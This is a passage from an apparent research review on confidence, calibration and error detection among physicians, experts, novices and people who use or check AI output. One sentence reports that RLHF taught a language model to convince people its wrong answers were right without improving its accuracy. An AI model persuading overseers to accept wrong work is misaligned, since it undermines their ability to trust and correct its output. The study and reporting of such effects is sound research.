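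Costa Filho and colleagues think calibration is hard to improve because physicians need the same knowledge to judge their confidence as to make the diagnosis, and may also need it to benefit from reflection. If so, teaching physicians about skin disease would improve their calibration more than teaching them about overconfidence. But the study of medical students found that calibration improved with years of education rather than with knowledge, and a recent experiment with residents found no direct link between knowledge and calibration.

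## Comparisons of experts with novices

If physicians need the same knowledge to judge how confident to be as to make a diagnosis, experts in any field should know better than novices when they are wrong. A grader who cannot factor a quadratic equation cannot tell whether a student has factored one correctly, so she also cannot see that her own verdict is mistaken. But expertise could also raise a checker's confidence faster than her accuracy, or make her feel sure about neighbouring topics she has never studied. The results for the GCSE maths markers hint at the first possibility, since the experienced markers began much more confident than the graduates but marked about as accurately.

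### Unskilled and unaware

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, made the best-known case that experts should judge themselves better. They argued that unskilled people carry a "dual burden", because they make more mistakes and also lack the skill to notice them. They tested people on humour, grammar and logic, then asked them how they compared with their peers. The quarter with the lowest scores had beaten about 12% of the others on average, but thought they had beaten about 62%. Psychologists call this pattern the Dunning–Kruger effect.

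One experiment used a task similar to checking. About 140 students solved ten logic problems and then marked each of their own answers right or wrong. Some got a short lesson in solving such problems before they did the marking. On average, students who had the lesson judged 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, and the others judged 6.3 correctly. Among the quarter who had scored worst on the problems, the averages were 9.3 with the lesson and 3.5 without it. Tossing a coin would have given an average of 5, so the weakest students without the lesson probably marked most of their wrong answers as right.

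### Would guessing produce the same pattern?

The gap of 50 percentage points between the weakest students' rank and their guess could arise without any special blindness on their part. The bottom quarter of any group has, by definition, beaten only about 12.5% of the group on average, as Scientific American points out. If nobody has any idea how they did and everyone guesses that they beat 60% of the others, the bottom quarter will overrate themselves by 47.5 points on average, and the top quarter, who really beat 87.5%, will underrate themselves by 27.5. This is close to the pattern Kruger and Dunning found, but in this example neither the best nor the worst performers have any insight into how they did. The pattern requires only vague self-estimates and a shared tendency to rate oneself above average, which people do have on many tasks.

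Luck adds to the effect through regression to the mean. A student who would normally rank in the middle of the class may have a bad day and land in the bottom quarter. If she estimates her rank from her usual ability, she will seem to overrate herself, while a student who reached the top by luck will seem to underrate himself. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, instead base their explanation on the limits of the scale, since someone who scores zero can only err by guessing too high.

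*The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* (McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Claessens and colleagues gave 2,043 hospital visitors a quiz about Covid-19 and asked them to rate their own knowledge out of ten. The bottom quarter got about 35% of the questions right and the top quarter about 55%, but people rated themselves at about 7 on average whatever their score. On this measure, the least knowledgeable visitors were the most overconfident. Yet when visitors rated how certain they were of each answer, the least knowledgeable were considerably less certain than those who scored best.

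In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) tested the dual burden more directly. They gave 151 students and graduates puzzles that showed a grid with one shape missing and two candidates to fill the gap. They used 48 puzzles to measure each person's skill and another 90 to measure everything else, so that luck on the first set could not distort the results on the second. After each of the 90 puzzles, people rated their confidence from 1 to 4. At the end, they estimated how they had done overall.

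The overall estimates reproduced the Dunning–Kruger effect. The less skilled people were, the more they overrated their rank (ρ = −0.57). But when people rated their confidence in single answers, weaker solvers were less confident on average. Average confidence in wrong answers was just under 2.5 at every skill level, but better solvers were much more confident than weaker ones in their right answers.

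Weaker solvers' confidence ratings also separated their right answers from their wrong ones less well. McIntosh and colleagues asked whether this was because they knew less about the puzzles or made poorer use of what they knew. From each person's answers, they calculated how well confidence could separate right from wrong if the person used all the information behind the answers, then compared that with how well it did. People of all skill levels used about the same proportion of their information. The researchers concluded that the dual-burden theory is wrong, since weak solvers have less information but do not judge it any worse.

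In Patton and Dunning (2026), *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?*, the transcript of a talk and conversation, Dunning argues that the statistical critics overlook established ways of correcting for the problem. Such corrections answer the part of the objection about luck in the test, but they do not remove the effect of vague and optimistic self-estimates. The experiment with the lesson is a better reply, and *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* cites it against the regression explanation. Regression alone should not make weak students who had the lesson so much better at marking their own answers than equally weak students who did not. But the experiment shows only that people who learn to solve a problem can mark it, which McIntosh and colleagues would not dispute.

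The dispute matters less for checking than for psychology, because both sides agree that less skilled people are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. A weak proofreader's confidence ratings will be less useful to an editor whether the proofreader lacks information or misuses it.

The puzzles may also overstate how well weak performers judge their own accuracy, because someone who cannot see the rule behind a grid usually knows that she is guessing. A proofreader who never learned the difference between "its" and "it's" has no such warning when she misses an error. McIntosh and colleagues allow that low skill might go with high confidence in special cases where a person misunderstands the task. Such cases may be more common in checking, where a grader can confidently apply a wrong formula to a whole pile of scripts.

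### What experts know about their wrong answers

Yuhan Han and David Dunning compared experts and laypeople in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. They chose experts by title or degree and recruited the laypeople online. Everyone answered questions about the field and said how confident they were in each answer.

*The Overconfidence Game*, an article by the John Templeton Foundation, which funded the project, reports that the experts were on average less overconfident than the laypeople because they got more answers right and were justifiably sure of those. When Han and Dunning looked only at wrong answers, the experts were as confident as the laypeople or more so.

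Dinerstein (2024) explains in *Trust me, I'm an expert* that Han and Dunning measured both resolution and "separation", the gap between a person's average confidence when right and when wrong. A person can have a large separation and still be very sure of her mistakes. Suppose an expert is 90% confident on average when right and 70% when wrong, while a layperson is 65% confident when right and 55% when wrong. The expert's separation is 20 points and the layperson's is 10, so the expert's confidence better distinguishes her right answers from her wrong ones. Yet a colleague who hears only their wrong answers will hear more confidence from the expert.

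Dinerstein also reports that once Han and Dunning accounted for question difficulty, the experts were no longer better calibrated and appeared more overconfident than the laypeople. Difficulty matters because experts find most questions in their field easy, and people are less prone to overconfidence on easy questions. Defining expertise by years of experience instead of titles made no difference.

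Experts and laypeople get different questions wrong, so it is too early to conclude that expertise makes people blind to their mistakes. Laypeople miss many questions that they know they can't answer. Experts miss fewer of these, so a larger share of their errors may come from questions that seem to have an obvious answer. In his talk, Dunning gives the example of asking in which season the Earth is closest to the Sun. Americans are about 80% sure of their answer, but only 15% correctly say winter, and most say summer. Someone who knew nothing about the Sun might be less sure. *Memory and truth* cites several studies in which people made more confident errors on topics where they had a lot of interrelated knowledge.

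This difference between the questions makes it hard to tell whether experts have worse judgement. The difference does not reassure someone who relies on an expert's check, because the misleading cases are the ones the expert gets wrong.

### Physicians at different stages of training

Experts and laypeople differ in many ways besides expertise, so it helps to compare people at different stages of the same training. *Do Physicians Know When Their Diagnoses Are Correct?* (Friedman, Gatti and colleagues, 2005) tested 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents and 72 faculty internists at three academic medical centres. Each person diagnosed nine of 36 difficult cases, using detailed two- to four-page summaries written by the researchers. The researchers judged confidence by asking people how likely they were to seek help with the case.

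*You think the diagnosis is correct* (Today's Hospitalist, 2005) reports that students had the highest alignment between confidence and correctness. Confidence and correctness were "aligned" when someone was confident and right, or doubtful and wrong. Most of the students' diagnoses were wrong, so a student who doubted every diagnosis would also have scored well. The students' higher alignment therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training makes self-knowledge worse.

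| | Students | Residents | Faculty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnoses that were right | about 26% | 44% | 50% |
| Cases aligned | 78% | 63% | 64% |
| Cases aligned if they had doubted every diagnosis | about 74% | 56% | 50% |
| Gain from their actual judgements | about 4 points | 7 points | 14 points |

The students' 26% is calculated from the other two groups' figures and the overall average of 40%. On this comparison, the faculty were best at judging which of their diagnoses to trust, although the students had the high alignment figure.

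The article also reports that overconfidence accounted for 41% of the residents' misaligned cases and just over 35% of the faculty's. These figures imply that residents were confident in about 27% of their wrong diagnoses and faculty in about 25%. When they were confident, residents were right about 59% of the time and faculty about 68%. These results do not suggest that faculty were more prone to confident mistakes than the less experienced residents.

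Both groups doubted nearly half of their correct diagnoses. Friedman and colleagues counted this as underconfidence, but it may have been prudence. The summaries often left out the biopsy or scan that would have settled the diagnosis, and a physician who is 70% sure of a serious diagnosis has good reason to ask a colleague.

In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026) showed the same 50 photographs of skin conditions to medical students, dermatology residents and board-certified dermatologists. For each photograph, participants chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 33% to 100%, and said what they would do next.

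| | Students | Residents | Dermatologists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overconfidence | 14.8 points | 5.5 points | 6.3 points |
| Resolution (gamma) | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Link between confidence and decision to act (gamma) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

Gamma runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. It measures resolution much like the area under the curve does, but leaves out ties. A gamma of 0.35 means that confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 67% of the time. For the students, this was true only about 53% of the time, hardly better than chance.

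The students were both the most overconfident and the worst at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The dermatologists did not differ significantly from the residents on either measure, but they were not significantly more accurate either, so the comparison is little evidence of the effect of extra expertise. The two groups differed clearly only in the last row, where the dermatologists' decisions followed their confidence more closely.

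Ten of the photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Across all three groups, people both misdiagnosed the melanoma and recommended doing nothing in 12% of these cases. These answers were the closest to passing faulty work, but Helm and colleagues do not report how confident people were in them. The study included only 14 students, and everyone worked from photographs without a patient's history, so the exact figures may not carry over to a clinic.

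These two studies fit Kruger and Dunning's expectation better than the opposite one, at least in comparisons of students with qualified physicians. They fit less well with the idea that calibration improves steadily over a whole career. The medical review by Aiyer and colleagues likewise found that experience improved calibration in some studies but not in others.

### Feeling like an expert

People sometimes claim to know about things that do not exist, such as invented cheeses and stereos, and feeling like an expert may make this more likely. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning (2015) asked people how much they knew about a list of terms, some of them invented. People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of invented financial terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. The link was specific to the field, so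 people who thought they were good at biology tended to overclaim in biology.

MindBlog's *Overclaiming* (2015) quotes the result of an experiment that tested whether feeling expert causes people to overclaim. The researchers gave people either an easy or a hard geography quiz. Those who took the easy quiz felt more expert and then claimed to be familiar with more places that do not exist. The quiz had presumably taught them little geography, so feeling expert seems to have been enough to make them overclaim.

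*Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) found that people who knew more about a topic were less likely to overclaim, while those who felt more expert were more likely to. According to the journal's newsletter (OBHDP, 2024), the result comes from a combined analysis of 17 studies, and the protection from real expertise is modest. Since learning about a subject usually also makes people feel more expert, a course or a career could increase or reduce overclaiming overall.

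In one class, teaching seems to have made students more likely to claim knowledge of things that don't exist. Dunning describes in his talk how he and his colleagues asked students about invented concepts in psychology and law. After a semester's course on the subject, 83% of the students claimed some knowledge of them, far more than in a comparison class, and some still did two years later. A semester may be enough to make unfamiliar legal phrases sound plausible, but not enough for students to learn which ones exist.

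More advanced study does not guarantee caution. In *The Curse of Expertise*, people with more education accurately judged how well they could explain familiar topics in general, but overrated how well they could explain topics from their own college major. Similarly, a reviewer might pass an argument in her own specialty without trying to fill in a missing step, because she feels she could.

Novices would not necessarily catch more errors than experts. Dunning is also testing how well people judge scientific headlines, some true and some with the meaning reversed. People of all kinds tend to call headlines true. Those who know more science are somewhat better at recognising true headlines, but he says their greatest advantage is in rejecting false ones, which is most of what a checker does.

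### Rarer errors, held with more confidence

Experts can be more confident than novices in the wrong answers they accept, even if neither group is overconfident. Suppose an expert and a novice check the same 1,000 exam answers, of which 200 are wrong. Neither rejects a correct answer, but the expert catches 160 of the wrong ones and the novice catches 100. For each answer they accept, both say they are either 96% or 80% confident that it is correct.

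| | Expert | Novice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors missed | 40 | 100 |
| Passes at 96% confidence | 800, of which 32 are wrong | 500, of which 20 are wrong |
| Passes at 80% confidence | 40, of which 8 are wrong | 400, of which 80 are wrong |
| Share of missed errors passed at 96% confidence | 80% | 20% |

The expert and the novice are both perfectly calibrated, since 4% of the items they pass with 96% confidence are wrong, as are 20% of those they pass with 80% confidence. The expert misses far fewer errors, but she is highly confident about four-fifths of those she misses, compared with a fifth for the novice. She passes nearly everything with high confidence and is usually right, so most of her mistakes are among the items she passes confidently.

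4% of the expert's confident verdicts are wrong, and 80% of her wrong verdicts are confident. These two figures are easy to confuse. A student deciding whether to trust a mark needs the first, which is reassuring. A school looking for the remaining errors needs the second, because only the 40 errors she missed are left. If the school rechecks every pass she doubted, it will find at most 8 of them.

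If a perfect second reader rechecked all the doubtful passes, 32 errors would remain in the expert's work and only 20 in the novice's. That does not make the novice the better choice, because the school would have to recheck 400 of his passes and only 40 of hers. If the school also rechecked 400 of the expert's passes, including all 40 doubtful ones and a random 360 of the confident ones, it would find about 22 errors and leave about 18.

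A little overconfidence makes the expert's errors much harder to anticipate. If she had said 99% instead of 96% about her 800 confident passes, she would have been overconfident by only three points, a gap that most of the studies described so far could not have detected. But the school would have expected 8 errors among those passes when there were actually 32.

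## Experiments on people who work with AI help

A novice who gets help from a chatbot may become like the expert in that example, making fewer errors but feeling more confident in the answers that are still wrong. To test this, researchers have people solve problems with AI help and then judge their own performance. Solving a problem is different from checking someone else's solution, but a person who submits an answer has in effect approved it.

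Suppose a student answers 100 questions alone and gets 60 right. She is 75% confident in each right answer and 50% confident in each wrong one, so her average confidence is 65%, five points above her accuracy. With an AI assistant, she gets 80 right. If her average confidence rises to 85%, it has risen as much as her accuracy, and she is still overconfident by five points. If it rises to 95%, her improved accuracy justifies only 20 of the 30 extra points. She could also lose resolution, the ability to tell her right answers from her wrong ones, without becoming more overconfident. This would happen if she were 85% confident in every answer. A finding that AI "made people more confident" is consistent with all three changes.

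### Mistaking help for ability

Before chatbots became common, Fisher and Oppenheimer (2021) studied a related mistake. *Harder Than You Think* reports eight experiments with 2,440 people on memory, general knowledge and problem solving. They explain the mistake by saying that people credit themselves with success that came from outside help. People judged themselves more accurately when the help was delayed or when they had to choose to take it. A delay probably gives people time to notice they are stuck, and having to ask makes it harder to forget that they needed help.

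People who choose to get help can still overestimate how well they would do without it. Bi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Assistance Types on The Overconfidence of Help-Seekers*, gave 126 college students ten general-knowledge questions. Some could search the internet, some could ask the experimenter, and the rest worked alone. The students then predicted how many similar questions they could answer without help, and answered ten more. Those who had searched the internet were more overconfident than either other group. In a second experiment, with 192 students, asking people to keep thinking about the question while they sought help reduced this overconfidence among those who searched the internet, but made no difference among those who asked a person.

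One study found the reverse with AI. In Ballotti's doctoral dissertation, *AI Assistance and Metacognitive Calibration* (2026), students watched a statistics lecture and then practised with constant access to AI, delayed access or no access. Students with constant access had lower expectations for a later test without AI than students who had practised alone. They had reason to be cautious, because practising with AI harmed test results. Delayed access did not significantly improve learning. Perhaps seeing AI solve a problem she could not start shows a student that she can't do it, whereas looking up a fact makes her feel that she already knew it.

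Bi et al. and Ballotti both asked people to predict how they would do without AI. Those predictions are relevant to a grader who marks with AI one term and without it the next. But if she keeps the tool, her school needs to know whether she can judge the marks she gives with it.

### Twenty logic problems with ChatGPT

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on judging work done with AI. *Computers in Human Behavior* later published the work under a different title. The main results are the same in both versions, according to *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025).

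In the first study, 246 people in the United States answered 20 multiple-choice logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. They had ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, open beside each problem and had to send it at least one message before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer on a slider from 0 ("unsure") to 100 ("certain"). At the end, they estimated how many of the 20 they had got right.

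On average, the people using ChatGPT got 12.98 problems right but estimated 16.50, about three and a half too many. They did better than the 3,543 people who attempted the same problems without AI in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021), who averaged 9.45. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than the people using it.

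Many participants seem to have done little more than pass on ChatGPT's answers. About 59% described relying on it heavily, and roughly three-quarters of all participants' messages were copies of the problems. Fernandes and colleagues count the 136 people who got 14, 15 or 16 right as having outperformed ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's average was just below 14, so someone who copied every answer would often score 14 or more.

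Participants overrated ChatGPT at least as much as they overrated themselves. After the task, they guessed on average that it would have got about 17.7 right on its own, although some must have entered impossible scores above 20, which may have raised the average. Their average estimate of their own score without AI was 11.6 both before and after the task. If they had been taking credit for ChatGPT's answers, as Fisher and Oppenheimer suggest, this figure should have risen. Being asked separately about scores with and without AI may have prevented that by reminding participants of the difference.

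Another 53 people said they worked out their own answers and used ChatGPT to check them. According to the paper, they averaged 10.5 correct answers but estimated 16, the largest gap of any group. That figure may be a mistake, because the paper's group averages are inconsistent with its overall average. If it is correct, it would be an important warning about using AI as a second reader.

### The unaided group in the second study

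The first study had no unaided group of its own, so it cannot show whether AI caused the overestimate. For the second study, Fernandes and colleagues recruited 500 people, half to work with ChatGPT and half to work without it. They promised both groups a small bonus for estimating their scores accurately, and analysed the results of 452 people.

| | Without AI | With ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
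| Problems right, out of 20 | 9.71 | 13.31 |
| Estimated right | 13.62 | 17.13 |
| Overestimate | 3.91 | 3.82 |
| Confidence in right answers | 77.6 | 86.0 |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 73.0 | 82.6 |
| Area under the curve | 0.61 | 0.62 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 problems and their estimates by 3.5, so on average their extra confidence was justified. People with and without ChatGPT both overestimated their scores by nearly four problems. (Other figures in the paper imply that the unaided group averaged 9.5, which would make its overestimate slightly larger.) The title of Aalto University's announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is therefore too strong, since people overestimated themselves about as much without AI.

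The confidence ratings for single answers are, if anything, more favourable to AI. Average confidence across right and wrong answers rose from about 75 without AI to 85 with it, while accuracy rose from 49% to 67%. If we read the ratings as percentages, overconfidence fell from about 27 points to 18. This fits the usual pattern of greater overconfidence on harder tasks, since ChatGPT in effect made the problems easier.

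There is also no clear sign that people with ChatGPT lost resolution. The area under the curve was almost the same in the two groups, and close to the 0.61 for the History examiners' grades. But the area tends to rise as a task gets easier, so people with ChatGPT could have lost a little resolution even though the areas were similar. A comparison that adjusted for the difference in accuracy would be a better test.

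Overestimating a score by four problems is still a bigger concern when fewer errors remain. People with ChatGPT got 6.7 problems wrong but thought they had got only 2.9 wrong, so their estimate left out more than half of their errors. The unaided group's estimate left out 38% of theirs. A better model could remove the gap between estimated and actual scores without its users learning anything. If ChatGPT had got 17 problems right and people had copied its answers, an estimate of 17 would have been correct, even from someone with no idea which three were wrong.

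### Why the historical comparison misled

The first study compared AI users with people in Jansen and colleagues' historical data, who had worked without AI, and concluded that the AI users were about twice as biased. But the group without AI in the second study was far more overconfident than the people in the historical data. Fernandes and colleagues' statistical model implies that someone in the historical group with an average score of 9.45 would have estimated about 10.7, little more than one problem too high.

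The second study's smaller sample is unlikely to be the main reason its results differ from the first study's, although Fernandes and colleagues suggest this explanation, because the model's 95% intervals for the bias of the two unaided groups are far apart (0.21 to 0.25 in the historical data and 0.58 to 0.95 in the second study). The groups probably differed in who took part, how carefully they worked, or how they responded to the promised bonus. Any of these differences could have looked like an effect of AI in the first study.

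Uneven exclusions weaken the second study's comparison. The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI but only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. Leaving out the people who rushed would have made the unaided group look more overconfident than it was if they knew they were guessing, but less overconfident if they rushed because the problems seemed easy.

### Low scorers and people who know about AI

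Fernandes and colleagues also reported that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared when people used AI. Their model gives each person a skill level θ and uses two equations:

- share of problems right = Φ(θ)
- estimated share right = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

The function Φ turns a position on a bell curve into a share, so zero becomes 50% and higher numbers become larger shares. The bias b is positive if people in a group tend to overrate themselves. The noise σ measures how weakly their estimates follow their skill. If σ is 1, b shifts everyone's estimate by the same amount on the bell-curve scale. If σ is above 1, low scorers overrate themselves more than that, and high scorers less. Fernandes and colleagues therefore count the Dunning–Kruger effect as present only when b is above 0 and σ is above 1.

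In the first study, σ was 1.01 with ChatGPT and 1.78 in the historical data. In the second, it was 1.13 with ChatGPT and 1.53 without. The second study's figures imply these estimates:

| Problems really right | Estimate without AI | Estimate with ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 52% | 48% |
| 50% | 69% | 71% |
| 75% | 82% | 88% |

The two columns are not very different. With ChatGPT, the 95% interval for σ ran from 0.93 to 1.36, so the data are compatible with either no Dunning–Kruger effect or a weak one. The raw scores do not support Dolan's claim that low and high performers inflated their scores by similar amounts. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 problems and the highest-scoring group by 1.7.

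A deeper problem is that this result may not be about skill. Most people's scores with ChatGPT depended largely on its answers, so the difference between 14 and 16 may have been mostly luck. A good logician and a poor one who both copied ChatGPT's answers would have the same expected score. To learn whether AI changes how unskilled people judge themselves, researchers would first have to measure each person's skill without AI, as McIntosh and colleagues did by using a separate set of puzzles.

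In both studies, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more (r = 0.21 in the first and 0.20 in the second). They did not score any better. In the second study, their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well (r = −0.21), but the correlation in the first study was smaller and not significant.

These relationships are weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation between people. Technical understanding was also self-reported, and people who overrate their knowledge of AI may also overrate their performance on logic problems, with or without a chatbot. The second study could not test this because only the group with ChatGPT answered the literacy questions. The results give an employer little reason to expect staff who call themselves knowledgeable about AI to judge their AI-assisted work better, but they do not show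 that teaching people about AI makes their judgement worse.

### When the assistant gives wrong answers on purpose

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave a chatbot hidden instructions that made it right on some questions and wrong on others, whereas Fernandes and colleagues did not control ChatGPT's mistakes. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions adapted from a test on which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Participants with access to the chatbot chose to use it on more than half the questions.

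In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also raised their confidence, even when their answers were wrong. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’ to describe what happens*, people accepted 93% of the chatbot's correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, and their confidence was 11.7% higher than that of people working alone. Treated as checkers, they caught only 20% of the chatbot's errors.

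This is evidence that AI can raise confidence more than it raises accuracy, and it is better evidence than Fernandes and colleagues' second study. On the questions where the chatbot was wrong, accuracy fell while confidence rose. If the chatbot was wrong on half the questions, overall accuracy rose by only about 5 points, probably less than confidence did.

However, the researchers chose how often the chatbot was wrong, and people used to better chatbots may have had good reason to feel sure. This explanation for their confidence is weaker in the third experiment, where people learned after each question whether they were right and earned money for correct answers. They could have discovered that the chatbot was unreliable, yet its wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

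Higher confidence after errors does not show that people lost resolution, because the chatbot may have raised their confidence in right answers just as much. To show a loss, Shaw and Nave would need to test whether people with the chatbot had a smaller gap in confidence between right and wrong answers than people without it.

### Physicians with good and bad advice

Professionals might resist bad advice better than online volunteers. Trials with physicians have mostly measured how well they reason with a chatbot rather than how sure they feel.

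Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76% for this group and 74% for the others, but the difference was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have trusted their own judgement over better advice, or they may have asked GPT-4 less useful questions than the researchers did. The trial measured reasoning, time and the accuracy of the final diagnosis, so it cannot show whether the physicians were too confident.

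Caplin, Li and colleagues report in a working paper that people with well-calibrated beliefs about their own ability make better use of AI assistance. For example, a physician who can tell which of her diagnoses are less reliable can follow the AI on those and keep her own view on the rest. If she is equally sure of all of them, she has to judge the AI's advice by something else, such as how well it is written.

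NEJM Clinician reports that in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI literacy course worked on six cases with optional help from ChatGPT. About 70% consulted it. Physicians whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose version did not. The trial report, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes the aim as comparing faulty advice with error-free advice. Because both groups had access to ChatGPT, the lower scores might mean that bad advice misled physicians, or only that they missed the benefit of good advice. Shaw and Nave's experiments could separate these possibilities because they included people with no chatbot.

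*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with serious errors planted in the advice on three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating of its advice on each case, based on the judgement of three other language models. This group scored significantly higher than the physicians who saw the advice alone, which suggests that physicians without the ratings often failed to doubt the bad advice or to act on their doubts. They may have ignored their doubts as the medical residents did, who sought help on hardly more of their wrong diagnoses than their right ones.

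A trial of this design could show whether physicians doubted the faulty diagnoses they adopted if each physician also gave the probability that her diagnosis was right. Seventy-two physicians with six cases each would provide 432 ratings, half of them after faulty advice. If physicians who adopted a faulty diagnosis were as sure as those who adopted a correct one, they had not noticed the error. If they were less sure, they needed a rule for acting on their doubts more than a warning. A third group without ChatGPT would show whether the advice had raised confidence more than accuracy.

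## Experiments on people who check AI-written work

People who check AI-written work, such as a proof, a program or a set of marks, only have to decide whether it is right. By contrast, a physician who consults a chatbot still has to give her own diagnosis.

In an early experiment, Wen and colleagues found that training a language model on human approval made it better at convincing people that its answers were right, but no better at the tasks themselves (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). People therefore accepted more of its wrong answers. The models in that experiment are now old. More recent experiments plant errors in AI output and count how many of them checkers catch, and a few also ask the checkers how sure they are.

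### Experts who check an AI's ratings

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether experts could spot bad ratings from an AI system that evaluates teaching videos. The system scores each video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and gives its reasons. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first scored 12 videos by themselves. They then saw the AI's scores, rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by two points or more. They warned participants that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them about the alterations.

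The main comparison is between 26 altered scores and 80 unaltered ones within a point of the correct score. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as catching an error, the experts caught 44% of the altered scores and wrongly objected to 10% of the 80 unaltered ones. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

Yet the area under the curve was 0.77, well above chance. An altered score usually got a lower agreement rating than a good one, even when the rating was not low enough to count as a catch. The paper gives average ratings of 2.73 for altered scores and 3.85 for good ones. This invented set of ratings reproduces those averages, the area and both of the percentages above:

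| Agreement with the AI | Altered scores | Good scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% | 2% |
| 2 | 29% | 8% |
| 3 | 27% | 18% |
| 4 | 26% | 47% |
| 5 | 3% | 25% |

In this example, more than a quarter of the altered scores get a 3, which is neither agreement nor disagreement. If a 3 also counted as a catch, the detection rate would rise to 71% and the false alarm rate to 28%. Someone could use the 3s to choose which scores to send for a second opinion, although the experts had not rejected those scores.

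Agreement is an imperfect measure of confidence, because an expert who gives a 2 may be sure that the AI is slightly wrong or may only suspect that it is badly wrong. The experts could also compare the AI's scores with their own earlier ones, so people who see only the AI's output might catch fewer errors.

The experts changed 21% of their own scores after seeing an altered AI score and 17% after seeing a good one. Dong and colleagues suggest that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. Keeping their own score was usually the right response, because an expert who distrusted the AI's score had no reason to change hers. Rarely changing scores was more of a loss when the AI's scores were good, because some of them could have improved the experts' own.

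It is less clear how often the altered scores misled people. According to the paper, 17% of the revised scores moved towards the altered score and away from the correct one, which would be about 11 of the 66 or so revisions. But the paper compares this with the 16% of all ratings that were helpful revisions. If the 17% is also a share of all ratings, about 53 of the 66 revisions moved towards the altered score.

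One researcher decided the correct scores after looking at the experts' first ratings, their discussion and the AI's comments. The area was still 0.77 or 0.78 with four other answer keys, but the experts' own mistakes could affect those keys too. For example, all 12 experts accepted one video's explanation as essentially correct, although it put DNA replication at the wrong stage of the cell cycle. The AI flagged the error, but a key based on the experts' ratings would count its objection as a mistake.

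### Three aids for verifying an AI's answers

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 members of the American public to check answers that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong by asking the AI for plausible but incorrect ones, then lightly editing these to match the correct answers in format and detail. Each person judged 15 answers as correct or incorrect and rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 5.

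One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation written by an AI. A chart in the paper shows the share of wrong answers that were caught. The values given here for that share, and those in the last two rows of the table, are calculated from the paper's other numbers, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

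| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds per correct verdict | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Average confidence | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Verdicts that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Accepted answers that were wrong | about 11% | about 9% | about 21% |

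People with the AI explanation worked fastest and were as confident as anyone else, but they missed about three in five of the wrong answers. The groups' overall accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount, because people with the explanation also rejected very few right answers. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, this group would have been the most accurate, at about 95%, while still missing most of the errors.

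Pooling accepted and rejected answers also hides the problem in the confidence ratings. Answers that people accepted after reading an AI explanation were wrong about twice as often as those accepted after consulting the article, so people should have been less confident in them. But when people who read the explanation rejected an answer, they were right about 90% of the time, compared with 78% for those who had the article, so they had reason to be more confident in their rejections. These differences could cancel out in an average. Irons and colleagues would have to report confidence in accepted answers separately to show whether people were too confident in them.

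The AI explanations also made the test severe. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected anyway. An explanation that gave the case for and against each answer might do less harm.

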